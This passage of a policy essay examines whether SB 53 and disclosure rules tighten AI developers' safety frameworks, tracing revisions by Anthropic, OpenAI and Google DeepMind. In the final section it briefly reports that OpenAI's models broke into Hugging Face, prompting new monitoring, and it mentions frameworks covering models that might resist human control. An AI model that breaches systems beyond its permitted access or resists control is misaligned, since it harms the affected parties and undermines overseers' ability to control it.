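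Only the last two rows resemble a confidential filing, and neither gives much reason to expect that filing alone makes a company more careful. Filing may still have some effect. Banks might have reported even lower risks if nobody had been checking, and a company might already have taken a private letter from the SEC seriously in ways that share prices don't reveal. But the evidence that disclosure raises standards is much stronger for publication than for confidential filing.

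A bigger obstacle to applying these results to AI is that the mine owners, water suppliers and restaurants had to meet standards that someone else had written. A supplier whose water contained too much lead could clean the water, manipulate the samples or accept the embarrassment of the annual report, but it couldn't raise the legal limit. An AI developer sets its own thresholds, so it can also change the standard, which is usually the easiest option.

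The medical researchers are the closest match to AI developers because they chose which outcomes to measure. Registration seems to have held them to those outcomes, but nothing in Kaplan and Irvin's data suggests that it led them to choose better ones. A law requiring AI developers to file their thresholds would probably do more to prevent them from quietly changing the thresholds between testing and release than to make the thresholds strict.

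### How AI frameworks changed before SB 53

Frontier developers have published safety frameworks since 2023, though no law required it at first. Their revisions to these frameworks show how companies respond when a written promise becomes hard to keep.

Anthropic has documented its changes in the most detail. Its first policy, from September 2023, called for tests every three months and a sixfold safety buffer, measured in effective computing power, between a model and the next danger level. The second version, from October 2024, extended the interval to six months and replaced the buffer with informal estimates. It also dropped tests specified in advance in favour of an argument that the model was far enough from the threshold. Anthropic said that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand, and that the science couldn't yet support a precise buffer.

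On the same day, Anthropic disclosed that it had not met some of the first version's requirements. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and in one area it hadn't designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It judged that neither lapse had made its models much riskier and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility.

This is a fairly clear case of a standard becoming vaguer, and it happened more than a year before SB 53 took effect, when there was no prospect of a fine. The reasons were respectable, since a precise buffer that nobody can measure gives false comfort. But the old rule had the advantage of being exact enough for Anthropic to notice that it had broken it.

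In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could meaningfully help state chemical and biological weapons programmes, and split its threshold for AI research into two levels. It also withdrew a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. In May, it stopped requiring its third security level to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that level. Anthropic argued that the dangers at that level came mainly from large numbers of users getting past safeguards, so theft by a few employees hardly changed the risk. Even if that is right, narrowing a requirement just before having to meet it is likely to raise suspicion.

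OpenAI's April 2025 revision is harder to classify. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing a "high" risk model with suitable precautions, and even a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar. Some of this loosening comes from a change in scoring, because OpenAI used to rate a model's risk after safeguards and now rates its abilities first, then decides whether the safeguards are good enough. A well-protected model could therefore be "medium" under the old system and "high" under the new one.

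A company's safety framework can evidently become clearer while binding the company less. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as strengthening the requirements for minimizing severe risks. An outside commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new version more sensibly organised and better on the dangers of misaligned models inside the company. But it said the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards didn't specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked.

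OpenAI also stopped assessing political persuasion as a risk under the framework and turned to its terms of service and monitoring instead. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a capability level for harmful manipulation and extended its framework to models that might resist human control. The two companies moved in opposite directions on much the same risk within five months, under the same laws.

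### What changed after SB 53 took effect

Anthropic published the largest revision by any of the three companies on 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect.

Before the third version, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. The third version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the strictest requirements are now in the second group, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It reasons that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the world may be less safe.

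In the same revision, Anthropic promised more disclosure through the Risk Reports, outside review of them, and public safety roadmaps whose goals are "not hard commitments". GovAI thought the reports and roadmaps valuable, though they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. It preferred honesty about constraints to promises that Anthropic wouldn't keep, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

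Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it clarified that its research threshold referred to doubling the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity. Since doubling productivity doesn't necessarily double progress, the clarified threshold is harder to reach. In July it added that the threshold would not count as crossed if progress only held steady, even if it would have slowed dramatically without AI. That change took effect a week before the end of the period its August risk report covered. Anthropic still announced in November that it had met the threshold.

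Other changes in those months increased scrutiny. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can now request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and Anthropic must disclose when it has redacted a public report. However, Anthropic now has to share the unredacted version with only at least 200 of its staff, rather than with everyone who has regular clearance.

| Date | Revision | Main direction |
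| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.0 | Vaguer on tests and margins |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.1 | More thresholds, fewer advance promises |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | Clearer structure, looser on release |
| May 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Looser on insider theft |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 3 | Stricter, with more risks covered |
| **1 January 2026** | **SB 53 takes effect** | |
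| February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | Looser on pausing, stricter on reporting |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Somewhat stricter, still thin on governance |
| April to July 2026 | Anthropic, versions 3.1 to 3.4 | Research threshold harder to reach, more outside review |
| May 2026 | OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Separate document for legal requirements |

The dates alone can't show that SB 53 caused any of these changes. Companies were loosening some commitments and making others vaguer long before it took effect, and they had other reasons to revise their commitments. Their models were approaching thresholds that had once seemed remote, competition was intense, and the EU's rules arrived in the same period. All three companies are subject to SB 53, so there is no similar developer outside the law to compare them with.

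Companies now keep separate documents for the law, the clearest sign that they have responded to it. Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* voluntary and says it handles laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI did much the same in May, when it added the *Frontier Governance Framework* alongside the *Preparedness Framework*.

A company may have a practical reason to keep its compliance document separate from its voluntary policy, since laws define catastrophic risk differently and a single document could become unreadable. The separation also limits what the company can be fined for. If only the compliance document counts as the framework that SB 53 enforces, a developer can promise more in its voluntary policy with less legal risk when it falls short, although SB 53's ban on misleading statements still applies. A regulator who received only the compliance document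 could therefore be reading a less demanding standard than the one staff use.

Independent scores don't yet show whether SB 53 has made developers more open. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index rates companies out of 100 on what they publish about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the 2025 index added new questions and companies. The 2025 scores also came out that December, before SB 53 took effect, and the index covers many things besides release criteria, such as training data. The scores are therefore more useful as a baseline for judging the law than as evidence of its effect.

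### Practice, and what rivals can see

Companies' actions can differ from their written policies. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI added monitoring that takes up about 20% of its computing power, while it was still rewriting its framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Someone who had read only Anthropic's February revision, which made weaker promises about pausing, would not have predicted this pause.

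Both companies have also written rules that depend on what their rivals do, so disclosure could directly affect their standards. Anthropic promises to match or exceed its competitors' precautions, and to delay its own models until it can, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case for that model's safety. It concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether this condition holds. If its competitors had to publish their safeguard criteria and the evidence behind them, Anthropic would find it harder to claim that it lacked this information.

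OpenAI's clause instead lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI has promised to acknowledge the change publicly. Publishing everyone's thresholds could therefore tighten Anthropic's standard if the others were strict, and loosen OpenAI's if one of them was lax. A confidential filing would trigger neither clause unless the regulator told the companies what was in it.
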